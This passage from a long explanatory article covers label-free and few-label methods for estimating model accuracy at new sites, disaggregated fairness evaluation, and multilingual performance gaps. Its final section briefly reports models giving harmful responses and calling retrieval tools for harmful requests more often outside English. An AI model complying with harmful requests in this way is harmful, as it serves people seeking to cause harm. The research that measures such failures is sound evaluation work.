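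Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a more useful pattern across many pairs of neural networks. They plotted each pair's agreement on ID data against its agreement on OOD data, on the probit scale. Where accuracy followed a tight line, agreement did too, and the two lines had almost the same slope and offset. A team can calculate agreement without labels, so it can fit

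$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{agr}_{\text{OOD}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{agr}_{\text{ID}}) + b$$

and then use the same $a$ and $b$ to convert a model's ID accuracy into an estimate of its OOD accuracy.

On FMoW, the agreement line had a slope of 0.954 and an offset of −0.121. A model with 84.1% ID accuracy is at 1 on the probit scale, so its estimated OOD accuracy is 0.833 on that scale, or 79.8%. The true accuracy line, with a slope of 0.952 and an offset of −0.163, gives 78.5%. On iWildCam, where neither line fits closely, the same calculation gives 62.4% from the agreement line and 74.6% from the accuracy line.

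A refined version, ALine-D, also uses how often each model agrees with the others on the new data. Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be model $i$'s ID and OOD accuracy on the probit scale, and let $g_{ij}$ be its agreement with model $j$ on the same scale. Each pair gives one equation for the unknown $y$ values:

$$\frac{y_i + y_j}{2} = g_{ij}^{\text{OOD}} + a\left(\frac{x_i + x_j}{2} - g_{ij}^{\text{ID}}\right)$$

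With at least three models, a team can solve these equations by least squares. The models can be copies saved at different stages of one training run, although the estimates are then slightly less accurate. The table gives the average error in points.

| Test data | ALine-D | ATC | Average confidence | Agreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 9.0 |
| iWildCam | 5.0 | 12.1 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
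| Camelyon17 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.3 | 6.8 |

Baek and colleagues suggest checking whether agreement follows a line before relying on the estimates. This check correctly flags iWildCam and Camelyon17, where the R² for agreement was only 0.42 and 0.23. But passing it doesn't guarantee a good estimate, because the match between the agreement and accuracy lines is only an observed regularity. On CIFAR-10.2 both lines were very tight, yet their slopes differed significantly (0.84 for agreement and 0.77 for accuracy). The method also failed for other kinds of model, such as random forests, because their agreement and accuracy lines did not match.

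A good estimate for pooled data can be badly wrong for one site. Baek and colleagues fitted one line per dataset, so in iWildCam a single line covers all the new cameras. Of the three datasets in the table, only Camelyon17 tests a single new site. In the earlier three-site example, the best model had a pooled accuracy of 69.8% but scored 35% at site C. Even a perfect estimate of the pooled line would overstate the model's accuracy at site C by about 35 points.

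Measuring agreement at site C alone may not solve the problem. In a task with two classes, two models that are each right on 35% of the photographs can agree on anywhere from 30% to 100% of them. If better models increasingly rely on the same misleading background, they will make more of the same mistakes, and agreement will rise while accuracy falls.

### Tests at single cameras and hospitals

*ODP-Bench*, released in October 2025, compares ten label-free methods on 29 test sets, using 1,444 trained models. For each test set, it calculates the rank correlation between the models' predicted scores and their true accuracies, and counts a method as effective if the correlation is above 0.7. Agreement on the line was effective on 20 test sets and ATC on 19. Most methods did well on artificially corrupted images, which earlier studies had used most often, but poorly on many natural shifts.

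| Test set | What is new | ATC | Agreement on the line | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | artificial blur, noise and so on | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| FMoW | later years, regions pooled | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| iWildCam | 48 cameras, pooled | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Terra Incognita | one camera location at a time | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | one hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CheXpert | X-rays of women with disease | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

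No method worked on either camera-trap dataset, and both leading methods failed at the single hospital. A negative correlation between predicted and actual accuracy is worse than no information, because a hospital that chose the model with the highest predicted score would tend to get one of the less accurate models.

*Confidence optimal transport* worked best on Camelyon17, with a correlation of 0.80, but its correlation on Waterbirds was −0.96. The method compares the mix of classes a model predicts on new images with the mix of true labels in the ID data, and treats a large difference as a sign of errors. The Waterbirds test set contains only water birds on land backgrounds. A perfect model would predict "water bird" every time, which is far from the usual mix, so the method would give it a poor score. A camera that photographs only one or two species could cause the same problem.

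Rank correlations also don't measure how far off the accuracy estimates are, which a site manager needs to know. A method can rank the models correctly and still overestimate every model's accuracy by 20 points. The ten methods do not include ranking models by ID accuracy, which would do well wherever accuracy on the line holds.

Jeon and colleagues ran the most direct test across many single sites. They tried to predict at which of the 546 StreamTrap cameras BioCLIP 2 would do well without local training. The model's average confidence at each camera correlated moderately with its accuracy there, but many cameras lay far from the trend. They concluded that confidence alone is not enough to decide whether a new camera needs local training.

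Even the moderate correlation may overstate what we can learn about a camera from the model's confidence. The model chose from a list of species expected at each site. Its confidence cannot fall below 50% when the list has two species, but it can fall to 5% when the list has 20. A short list also makes a correct guess more likely, so cameras with short lists would tend to have both higher confidence and higher accuracy, regardless of image quality.

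Work from 2026 still depends on assumptions. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) estimates error rates separately for each deployment scenario. An optimal-transport method that uses the mix of labels in the training data as its reference was less sensitive than average confidence to changes in the predicted labels. Most of its errors were below 10 points, which may be small enough to detect a collapse in accuracy but not to choose between two good models. Its estimates could also be misleading at a site where the true mix of labels differs from the mix in the training data.

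### Testing for a drop in accuracy

A manager may only need to know whether accuracy at the new site is acceptable. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, turned this question into a statistical test. They first train a small model on labelled ID data to predict whether the classifier's answer is correct, using 12 signals such as its confidence and the gap between its two highest scores. This gives every image a probability of being classified correctly. Let $\mu_{\text{test}}$ and $\mu_{\text{new}}$ be the average probabilities on familiar and new data, and let $m$ be the largest acceptable drop in accuracy. The filter returns "suitable" only if it can reject the hypothesis

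$$\mu_{\text{new}} < \mu_{\text{test}} - m$$

and otherwise returns "inconclusive". The burden of proof is therefore on the model, as it should be if a wrong approval could do harm.

With $m = 0$, 92% of the decisions on unfamiliar FMoW data were correct, and the filter wrongly approved 1.8% of the cases in which accuracy had fallen. Across familiar and unfamiliar data together, it never approved the model when accuracy was more than 3 points lower than on the test data. That result covers about 8,400 of nearly 29,000 experiments, but the experiments reuse 46 portions of FMoW and three trained models, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent experiments would.

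The test's error rate is guaranteed only if the predicted probabilities are calibrated at the new site or the team knows how far off they are. In the example of the two hospitals with identical X-rays, the filter would have to give both the same verdict. Pouget and colleagues limit their method to covariate shift and recommend labelling a small local sample to correct the margin:

$$m' = m + \Delta_{\text{test}} - \Delta_{\text{new}}$$

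Each $\Delta$ is the estimated accuracy minus the true accuracy on labelled data. Suppose the margin is 5 points, and the filter overestimates accuracy by 1 point on the test data and by 8 points on 100 labelled images from the new site. The corrected margin is −2, so estimated accuracy must be at least 2 points higher at the new site than on the test data. With only 100 labels, though, the 8-point correction could be wrong by up to about 9 points. Pouget and colleagues made no such correction in their experiments.

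### Combining a few labels with predictions

Ten labelled X-rays from each of the two hospitals would almost certainly be enough to tell the one with 90% accuracy from the one with 10%. A small random sample of local labels therefore provides information that no number of unlabelled images can. *Prediction-powered inference* uses the unlabelled images to make the estimate from that sample more precise.

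Let $y_i$ be 1 if the model classifies photograph $i$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let $f_i$ be a prediction of $y_i$, such as the model's confidence. If the site has $N$ photographs and the team labels $n$ of them at random, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{acc}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} (y_i - f_i)$$

Suppose a model's average confidence is 80% over 2,000 photographs from a new camera. In a labeled random sample of 100 of them, its average confidence is 79%, but it is right on 65. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 14 points in the sample, so we subtract 14 points from 80% and estimate that the model's accuracy on all 2,000 photographs is 66%.

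The labelled sample corrects any consistent overconfidence, so a poor predictor makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Multiplying $f_i$ by a number $\lambda$ limits the loss of precision. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, and that a suitable choice makes it at least as precise as an estimate from labels alone.

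The number of labels saved depends on the correlation $r$ between $f$ and $y$ at the new site. With the best $\lambda$ and many unlabelled photographs, a team needs about $1 - r^2$ times as many labels as it would without the predictions. The 72 independent labels needed for a margin of 10 points at 75% accuracy would fall to 66 if $r$ is 0.3 and to 46 if $r$ is 0.6. Uninformative predictions save no labels, and the sample-size formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) then reduce to the classical ones.

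Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, measured the gain across many domains at once by estimating a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task, with about 27 labelled questions for each. Their weak predictor was whether one small, older model had answered the same question correctly, and their strong predictor was the share of all earlier models that had. The table gives the typical error in points.

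| Method | Weak predictor | Strong predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda = 1$ | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned $\lambda$ | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Tuned, then smoothed across related tasks | 7.0 | 5.9 |

With the strong predictor, an estimate from labels alone would need about 33 questions per task, instead of 27, to match the tuned method, and about 48 to match the smoothed one. With the weak predictor, tuning only kept the estimate from getting worse, and all the gain came from smoothing.

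A new camera is closer to the weak case because nobody has a record of how earlier models did on its photographs. The reserve would have to rely on something like the model's confidence instead. Most of the reduction in labeling would then come from using labels from similar cameras, and this smoothing can hide a failing site, just as shrinkage can.

The labelled sample must also be random, or the team must know each photograph's chance of selection and weight it accordingly. Kawano and colleagues showed this with 68,371 chatbot responses that users had rated. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear, then analysed them as if they were random. As the samples grew, the bias remained and the intervals narrowed around the wrong value, so they contained the true value less often. Prediction-powered inference does not correct this bias.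 A reserve that labels only the photographs its rangers question would therefore underestimate accuracy, however many it labelled.

Unequal sampling can still be useful if the team controls it. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) uses a model's predictions to decide which examples to label when the aim is to compare subgroups. A reserve could do the same with its forest and waterhole cameras, labelling more photographs where the predictions are least reliable and using the known selection probabilities to correct the estimates.

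## Reporting by group: the precedent from fairness research

Once a team has labelled enough images at each site, it still has to decide which scores to publish. Fairness researchers faced the same decision with groups of people and chose *disaggregated evaluation*, which means reporting a model's performance separately for each group. The practice has a precedent in medicine. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) notes that drugs tested only on men have led to overdoses in women, and that in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began to require separate clinical-trial results for groups such as age, race and gender.

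### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing test sets had too few darker-skinned women to be of much use. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, they were only 4.4% of the people. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist placed each person on a six-point scale of skin type, and the researchers called the first three types lighter and the other three darker. The last four columns of the table give error rates in percent.

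| Program | Overall accuracy | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 90.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 87.9 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

(The 6.0 for Face++ is probably a slip, since the program's other published figures imply an error rate of 9% to 10% for lighter women.)

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the test set and between 61% and 72% of the errors. Splitting the results by gender alone or skin type alone would have hidden much of this disparity. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, compared with 20.8% for darker-skinned women. That group had about 270 people, which gives a margin of error of 5 percentage points, so the gap is too large to be due to chance.

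The overall figure also depended on who was in the test set. With the same four error rates but IJB-A's mix of people, Microsoft's accuracy would have been 97.8%.

Skin type in these photographs nearly coincided with country. About 86% of the African politicians were darker-skinned, compared with 3% of the Europeans, and the European photographs tended to be sharper, with less variation in pose. As in the camera and hospital examples, a gap between skin types could have come from differences in how the photographs were taken. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis within South Africa, whose pictures were consistent and included both skin types. Microsoft's classifier got 23.8% of the darker women wrong there and made no other mistakes. The score for lighter women is based on only 27 people, but there were about 190 darker men, so the gap between darker women and darker men is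 reliable.

The cause is less clear. Buolamwini and Gebru warned that skin type might stand in for face shape or for how people present their gender. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) cites a later analysis in which Muthukumar concluded that skin type itself had a minimal effect on the classifications.

### What the companies changed

A follow-up audit, *Actionable Auditing*, retested the three programs in August 2018 on the same photographs. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest error rates among the four groups.

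| Program | Gap in 2017 | Gap in 2018 | Fall in overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 | 8.3 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 | 7.7 |

The auditors also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. Amazon's error rate for darker women was 31.4%, and Kairos's was 22.5%. These rates fit the view that public naming pushed the three named companies to act, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so there is no record of how much an unnamed company improved over the same period.

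Microsoft's error rate for darker women fell by 19 points, which accounts for about 4 of the 5.7 points of overall improvement. On a test set with IJB-A's demographic mix, the same drop would have raised overall accuracy by less than one point, so a company that tracked only overall accuracy would have had little reason to pursue that improvement.

IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker women in its own version of the test, while the auditors measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only answers in which its program was more than 99% confident.

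### Model cards and the choices behind them

Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to publish such results before anyone else had to uncover them. They proposed the *model card*, a one- or two-page document that accompanies a released model. It lists the intended uses, the test data, the metrics and decision thresholds, and the results for each group and combination of groups, with confidence intervals. Besides groups, the card covers two other kinds of factor, instruments (such as the camera and its settings) and environments (such as lighting and humidity).

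A model card also has to list both the factors that probably matter and those the developer tested, and explain any difference. The example card for a smile detector gives results by age and gender. It also includes a note that the test images had no labels for skin type, camera or lighting, so a buyer can see that these factors were not tested.

Model cards spread widely, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 of them. That count gives little indication of how many include results by group. Mitchell and colleagues themselves warned that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and described cards as one of many transparency tools, which also include outside audits.

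Even an honest developer has a lot of discretion in reporting results by group, and *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes the decisions involved. After setting the goal of the evaluation, a team has to choose which groups to compare. Race and gender matter because of how societies treat people, but assigning them from a photograph is error-prone and can be offensive. Skin tone and hairstyle are easier to see, but comparing results across them does not directly show how a system performs by race or gender.

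The choice of data limits what the evaluation can prove. An existing dataset is cheap but may contain few people from the group in question. Data from actual use reflects real conditions but can have the same shortage. Recruiting new participants gives the most conclusive results, but it costs the most and places the greatest burden on people who may already be disadvantaged.

Different metrics reflect the interests of different parties. If a face-recognition system controls an office door, false rejections harm employees and false acceptances harm the employer. It also matters whether groups are compared by difference or by ratio. Error rates of 1% and 10% are nine percentage points apart, but people in the second group face errors ten times as often.

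Barocas and colleagues leave open who should have the final say over evaluation by group. Developers can test every component before release, but they have an interest in the result. Outsiders are more credible, though they can usually see only the system's outputs. Some people may not want anyone to evaluate a system on their group at all, particularly if that requires a database of faces labelled by race.

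They consider most well-known evaluations exploratory, because it is hard to design a conclusive one that accounts for every other factor affecting performance. Holding those factors constant can hide part of the gap between groups. For example, poor light harms face detection more for darker skin, so a test in good light would miss some of the difference.

### What carries over to sites

Much of this applies to cameras and hospitals. A model card already has a place for the scanner or the type of flash. The warning about good light applies to a wildlife model tested only on daytime photographs. Barocas and colleagues also point out that testing face identification only on faces the system has detected leaves out the people it failed to detect. Similarly, a species score that covers only detected animals can be excellent at a camera where the detector misses half the animals.

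Labelling images by site is usually easier than labelling them by demographic group, because the file often records which camera or hospital an image came from and nobody has to guess a person's identity.

Sites are harder to list in advance than demographic groups. A developer can plan to report results for women over 60, but cannot report results for a camera that a reserve will install next year. The reserve also couldn't tell from a table of all 546 StreamTrap cameras which one most resembles its own. A more useful model card would show how widely scores vary between sites, how many images each score is based on, and how the model performs under conditions a buyer can check, such as infrared images, dense forest or a particular make of scanner. The buyer would still need a labelled local sample, because a new site can combine familiar conditions in an unfamiliar way.

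Accuracy gaps between groups of people also raise a question of fairness that gaps between cameras do not. If the model scores 60% in the forest and 95% at the waterhole, the manager needs to know whether 60% is good enough for the job. The same gap between groups of people may itself be unjust, and Barocas and colleagues note that it can compound existing injustices.

Regions and hospitals fall between data sources and groups of people, because people live in the regions and depend on the hospitals. The income gap on Dollar Street is a difference between data sources, but describing it only that way would leave out why it matters.

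### When a gap comes from the data

A performance gap between groups does not prove that the model treats one of them badly. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue that even the best possible predictor, one that knows the exact probability of each outcome given the available information, generally performs unequally across groups. This happens because some groups contain more cases that are hard to predict.

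Suppose 5% of patients with a clear scan and 40% of those with an ambiguous scan have a tumour. The most accurate answer for both groups is "no tumour", which is right for 95% of the clear scans and 60% of the ambiguous ones.

| | Clear scans | Ambiguous scans | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening clinic | 80% | 20% | 88% |
| Cancer centre | 40% | 60% | 74% |

No model using only these scans could close the 14-point gap by improving at the cancer centre. (Accuracy is a poor goal here, since this predictor never finds a tumour, but other metrics also vary with the mix of patients.)

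Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a *controlled evaluation* to the usual scores by group. The analyst picks a variable $V$ that might explain the gap, reweights the whole test set until $V$ has the same distribution as in group $a$, and computes the score $M_a$ on the reweighted data. The group's own score is then compared with it:

$$T_a = \mathrm{score}_a - M_a$$

If the two places supply equal numbers of scans and $V$ is the type of scan, the reweighted score for the cancer centre is 74%. This equals its actual score, so $T_a$ is zero and the mix of scans explains the whole gap.

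Now suppose the model gets only 50% of the cancer centre's ambiguous scans right. Accuracy there falls to 68%, but the reweighted score also falls, to 69.5%, because the centre supplies three quarters of the ambiguous scans in the pool. $T_a$ is therefore only −1.5. Reweighting the clinic's scans alone gives 74%, which puts the centre's full shortfall at 6 points. The comparison for a large site should therefore use only data from the other sites.

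The right choice of $V$ depends on how the groups differ. The first two rows apply when the model does not use group membership as an input.

| What differs between the groups | What to hold constant |
|---|---|
| Only the mix of inputs (covariate shift) | The inputs |
| Only how common each label is (label shift) | The true label |
| How inputs relate to labels, in other ways | The predicted risk, if the model is the best possible for each group |

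Pfohl and colleagues tried this on US census data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. Differences in people's recorded characteristics explained much of the gap between groups in predicting who earned over $50,000. Those differences generally did not explain the gaps in predicting who had public health insurance, and adding race or ethnicity as a model input improved those predictions for nearly every group.

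The method can also miss a bad model. If a wildlife model fails in every forest because its training data included few forest images, holding habitat constant will make the accuracy at each forest camera look normal. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that under covariate shift, even an arbitrarily poor model can pass.

Controlling for the whole image is even worse when the image shows which site it came from, as X-rays and camera-trap backgrounds often do. No other site then has similar images, so the reweighted score equals the site's score and $T_a$ is zero regardless of how the model performs. A team has to control for something coarser, such as species or time of day.

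Biased selection of the test data is harder to fix. A hospital may confirm diagnoses more often for sick patients than for healthy ones, by a margin that differs between groups. If so, a model can look well calibrated for every group in the records and still be wrong about patients outside them. Reweighting the data can't correct this without an assumption about how patients entered it.

Retraining tests more directly whether a group's images are inherently hard. Microsoft cut its gap from 20.8 points to 1.5 on photographs that the auditors had not shared with the companies, so most of the original gap was avoidable. Better training data also raised worst-region accuracy on FMoW by 16 points. Developers should try retraining before they blame a gap on difficult images.

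### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act will legally require some of this reporting for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment, credit and law enforcement, as well as AI in certain regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for use must state the system's expected accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. They must also state, "when appropriate", how the system performs for specific groups of people on whom the provider intends it to be used.

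Article 13 does not require providers to report results for each hospital. A provider that knows its model is less accurate on a certain scanner seems to have to disclose this as a known circumstance, but one that has tested its model only on a pooled dataset may have nothing to disclose. Even for groups of people, the phrase "when appropriate" makes it arguable whether a provider must report results. A reserve's species classifier may not count as high-risk, in which case Article 13 would not apply to it.

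These duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for systems covered by product-safety law from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the National Law Review, the later group includes medical devices. By August 2027 the European Commission must also specify where existing product law protects people well enough to limit some of the Act's requirements, including those in Article 13, so the rules for hospital software could still change.

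The same regulation lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias, subject to strict safeguards. For systems outside the high-risk category, it permits these bias checks but does not require them.

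## What a rising robustness trend says about one deployment

Until the EU's reporting duties take effect, a buyer often has little more to go on than a pooled score and a rising trend. The argument for relying on them runs like this:

1. Larger or newer models score higher on pooled OOD tests.
2. The buyer's site resembles the sites in the pool.
3. The newest model is therefore safe enough for that site.

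The claim about the trend needs a test that measures the failures the buyer cares about, on the kind of data the buyer has. Some shifts, such as the one to Camelyon17's test hospital, show no useful trend.

Similar-looking images are not enough to show that a site resembles those in the pool. Even a site drawn at random from the pool may have an accuracy far from the average. Jeon and colleagues list as an open question how to predict whether an untrained model will do well at a new camera.

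The conclusion needs a limit on harm, and harm depends on what a mistake costs as well as how often it happens. If site $d$ has error rate $e_d$ and an average cost $c_d$ per error, the average harm per case over equally large sites is

$$\overline{e\,c} = \bar e\,\bar c + \mathrm{Cov}(e, c)$$

Suppose nine sites have an error rate of 2% and each error does 1 unit of harm, while a tenth site has an error rate of 10% and each error does 50 units. The pooled error rate is 2.8% and the average harm per error across sites is 5.9 units. Multiplying them gives an expected harm of 0.17 units per case. The true average is 0.52, because errors are more frequent where they do more harm, and at the tenth site it is 5. The pneumothorax model had this problem because it missed more of the untreated cases, which are the more dangerous ones.

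### Why the trend still counts as evidence

Someone who knows nothing else about a site should still prefer the model with the better pooled score. In the earlier example of 48 cameras, only two or three had a truly falling trend, so that choice would be right at about 19 cameras in 20. On FMoW, better models also did better in their worst region.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan (2024) found that a few shared dimensions of capability account for the results of about 100 public language models across many tasks. Results on simpler tests also predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. If abilities rise together, progress on one task is a reasonable guide to progress on another.

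Groups with little data can also gain the most. When Wang and colleagues increased their training set from 10 billion to 100 billion image-text pairs, performance improved more on low-resource languages (those with little text online) than on standard Western tests. Telugu, which makes up less than 0.04% of the web, was one of the clearest cases.

All of this is much stronger evidence for choosing one model over another than for approving the chosen model, since even the best model available at a site can fail there too often.

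### Language models by country and language

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, measured how gaps between groups change as models grow. They trained 255 language models on three datasets, with computing budgets that differed by up to a factor of 100. For a computing budget $F$, they modelled the ratio of a group's error to a reference group's error as

$$G(F) = \frac{E_{\text{group}}(F)}{E_{\text{reference}}(F)} = \gamma F^{\Delta\beta}$$

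$\gamma$ sets the initial gap. If $\Delta\beta$ is negative, the group catches up, and if it is positive, the group falls further behind, even though its own error may still be shrinking.

Gaps between academic subjects mostly closed. In models trained on one dataset, the gap between error in the humanities and error in science and engineering shrank from 29% to 5% or less. The models also got better at predicting English text from every country, but their gaps with US English did not all narrow. With each tenfold increase in computing, the gap narrowed by 0.3% to 0.5% for Canada, stayed about the same for Singapore, and widened for Nigeria (0.3% to 0.8%) and Sri Lanka (0.5% to 0.9%). The models tended to improve more on text from countries that had more English speakers online when the texts were collected.

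These shifts are small. At 0.9% per tenfold increase, a thousandfold increase in computing would widen the gap by less than 3%. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the study measured text prediction. It is therefore stronger evidence that trends differ between countries than that today's models serve Nigerian users badly.

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models on more than 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages from 86 countries. It separated widely documented facts about a region from local knowledge found mainly in sources in the region's own language. The table gives percent accuracy on questions in their original language, averaged over languages.

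| Model | All questions | Widely documented facts | Local knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 45.1 | 50.5 | 36.1 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 59.9 | 68.5 | 46.9 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 67.3 | 80.0 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.1 | 79.4 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.5 | 86.1 | 72.5 |

Every model here scores lowest on local knowledge, but those scores rose about as much as the average. From the smallest Gemma to the newest, local knowledge gained 20.9 points and the average gained 22.2. From GPT-5.4-mini to GPT-5.5, local knowledge gained 10.0 points and the average gained 7.4. The gap between local knowledge and widely documented facts is less reassuring because it grew across the Gemma models, from 14.4 points to 23.0 and from 0.37 to 0.67 on the probit scale. Between the two GPT models, the gap shrank by about three points and barely changed on the probit scale.

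These categories still pool 91 languages. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best average, at 79.7%, but another model scored higher in 36 of the languages. Only eight of those 36 differences were statistically significant, and the overall ranking of models was similar in most languages. A buyer who went by the average would therefore usually get a good model, though not always the best one. On 13.6% of the questions about regional facts, the 23 models together did no better than guessing in either English or the original language. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the largest shares of such questions.

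Agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, show a wider gap. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) translated tasks on a simulated phone, such as searching emails and arranging events, from English into ten languages. All seven agents in their main comparison scored 8.8 to 18.4 points lower outside English. They also tested four sizes of Qwen 3.5, an open model family. The table lists these by average score, with success rates in percent calculated from the published averages and gaps.

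| Total parameters | English | Other ten languages | Gap in points | Gap on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion | 17.9 | 9.8 | 8.1 | 0.38 |
| 122 billion | 19.7 | 12.2 | 7.5 | 0.31 |
| 27 billion | 27.6 | 17.2 | 10.4 | 0.35 |
| 397 billion | 31.6 | 18.9 | 12.7 | 0.40 |

(The 27-billion model uses all its parameters at every step, while the others use only a fraction.)

Caciolai and colleagues correctly conclude that scale does not close the gap between English and the other ten languages. The gap grew from 8.1 points to 12.7, but parallel trends would produce most of that growth at these low success rates. The average score across the ten languages nearly doubled with scale, but it hides the result in Hindi, where the largest model succeeded on 9.2% of tasks, less than the smallest model's average outside English.

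For Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest agent, Caciolai and colleagues attribute about 55% of the gap to the agent's mistakes and 35% to faulty translation of the test. The size of the gap also depends on the scoring rule. Opus 4.7 trailed its English score by 9.1 points when one success in three attempts was enough, and by 17.5 when all three had to succeed. The larger figure is more relevant to a company that plans to leave the agent unsupervised.

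### Cases where a group stalled or fell

An older comparison of four models shows that the average can mislead badly over part of the range. *VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) asked each model where street photographs were taken, using 100 photographs from each of six countries and three answers per photograph. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Country, average | Country, Nigeria | Country, Russia | City, average | City, Nigeria |
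|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 24.8 | 30.3 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| LLaMA 3.2 | 75.4 | 38.3 | 76.7 | 21.8 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.2 | 77.7 | 60.3 | 35.4 | 14.7 |
| GPT-4o | 90.7 | 81.3 | 86.0 | 40.4 | 22.0 |

From LLaVA to LLaMA, accuracy in naming the city rose by almost 19 points on average but did not change in Nigeria. From LLaMA to Gemini, accuracy in naming the country rose by 11 points on average but fell by 16 in Russia. That fall is about two and a half standard errors if each photograph counts as one observation. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the fall is also the most striking of many comparisons in the table. GPT-4o did best in both countries, so someone who compared only the weakest and strongest models would have missed both problems.

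Results within single model families are mixed. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) noted that overall performance on 202 tasks tended to improve with scale, while performance on single tasks could stall or get worse. *Ticket-Bench* (2025), a multilingual test of agents, found that accuracy varied less between languages in the largest GPT-OSS models and in the largest Qwen3 models that use only some of their parameters at a time. In three other families, including the Qwen3 models that use all their parameters, accuracy varied more between languages as the models grew. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026) compared the parts of an image a model selects for the same phrase in English and in other languages. With a larger model, the gap in overlap between high-resource and low-resource languages grew from 0.114 to 0.143, on a scale where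 1 is a perfect match.

Even the largest models can be highly accurate for some groups and much less accurate for others. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), the largest Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 models scored almost 99% in the best-resourced languages. In the least-resourced languages, the largest models of all six families scored between 60% and 69% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy can also be low for a variety of English. *DialectLLM* (2026) found that larger models were better at recognising dialects, yet Claude Opus 4.1 identified Canadian English correctly only 33% of the time and called it American in 31% of the dialogues.

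Published results for the newest models are often too coarse to show whether a higher average hides a decline in one subgroup. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on a knowledge test in 42 languages, compared with 93.6% for Fable 5 and 89.0% for the smaller Sonnet 5. With averages this high, most languages must be doing well. But if the languages count equally, the average could have risen from 93.6% to 94.0% while one language fell 20 points, as long as the other 41 rose by 0.9 points on average. The card also warns that output quality varies by language.

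### Harmful answers outside English

A model can become more accurate without becoming safer. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which beat its predecessor on most capability tests, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt, the standing text a developer gives a model before the user's message, made these responses less frequent.

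Safety training in English also doesn't fully transfer to other languages. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested whether ten models would call a web-retrieval tool for a harmful request. They did so 46.9% of the time in English and 67.4% in the other six languages, and all ten models had a higher average rate outside English. Choosing a different model from this group would have changed the size of the problem but not removed it.

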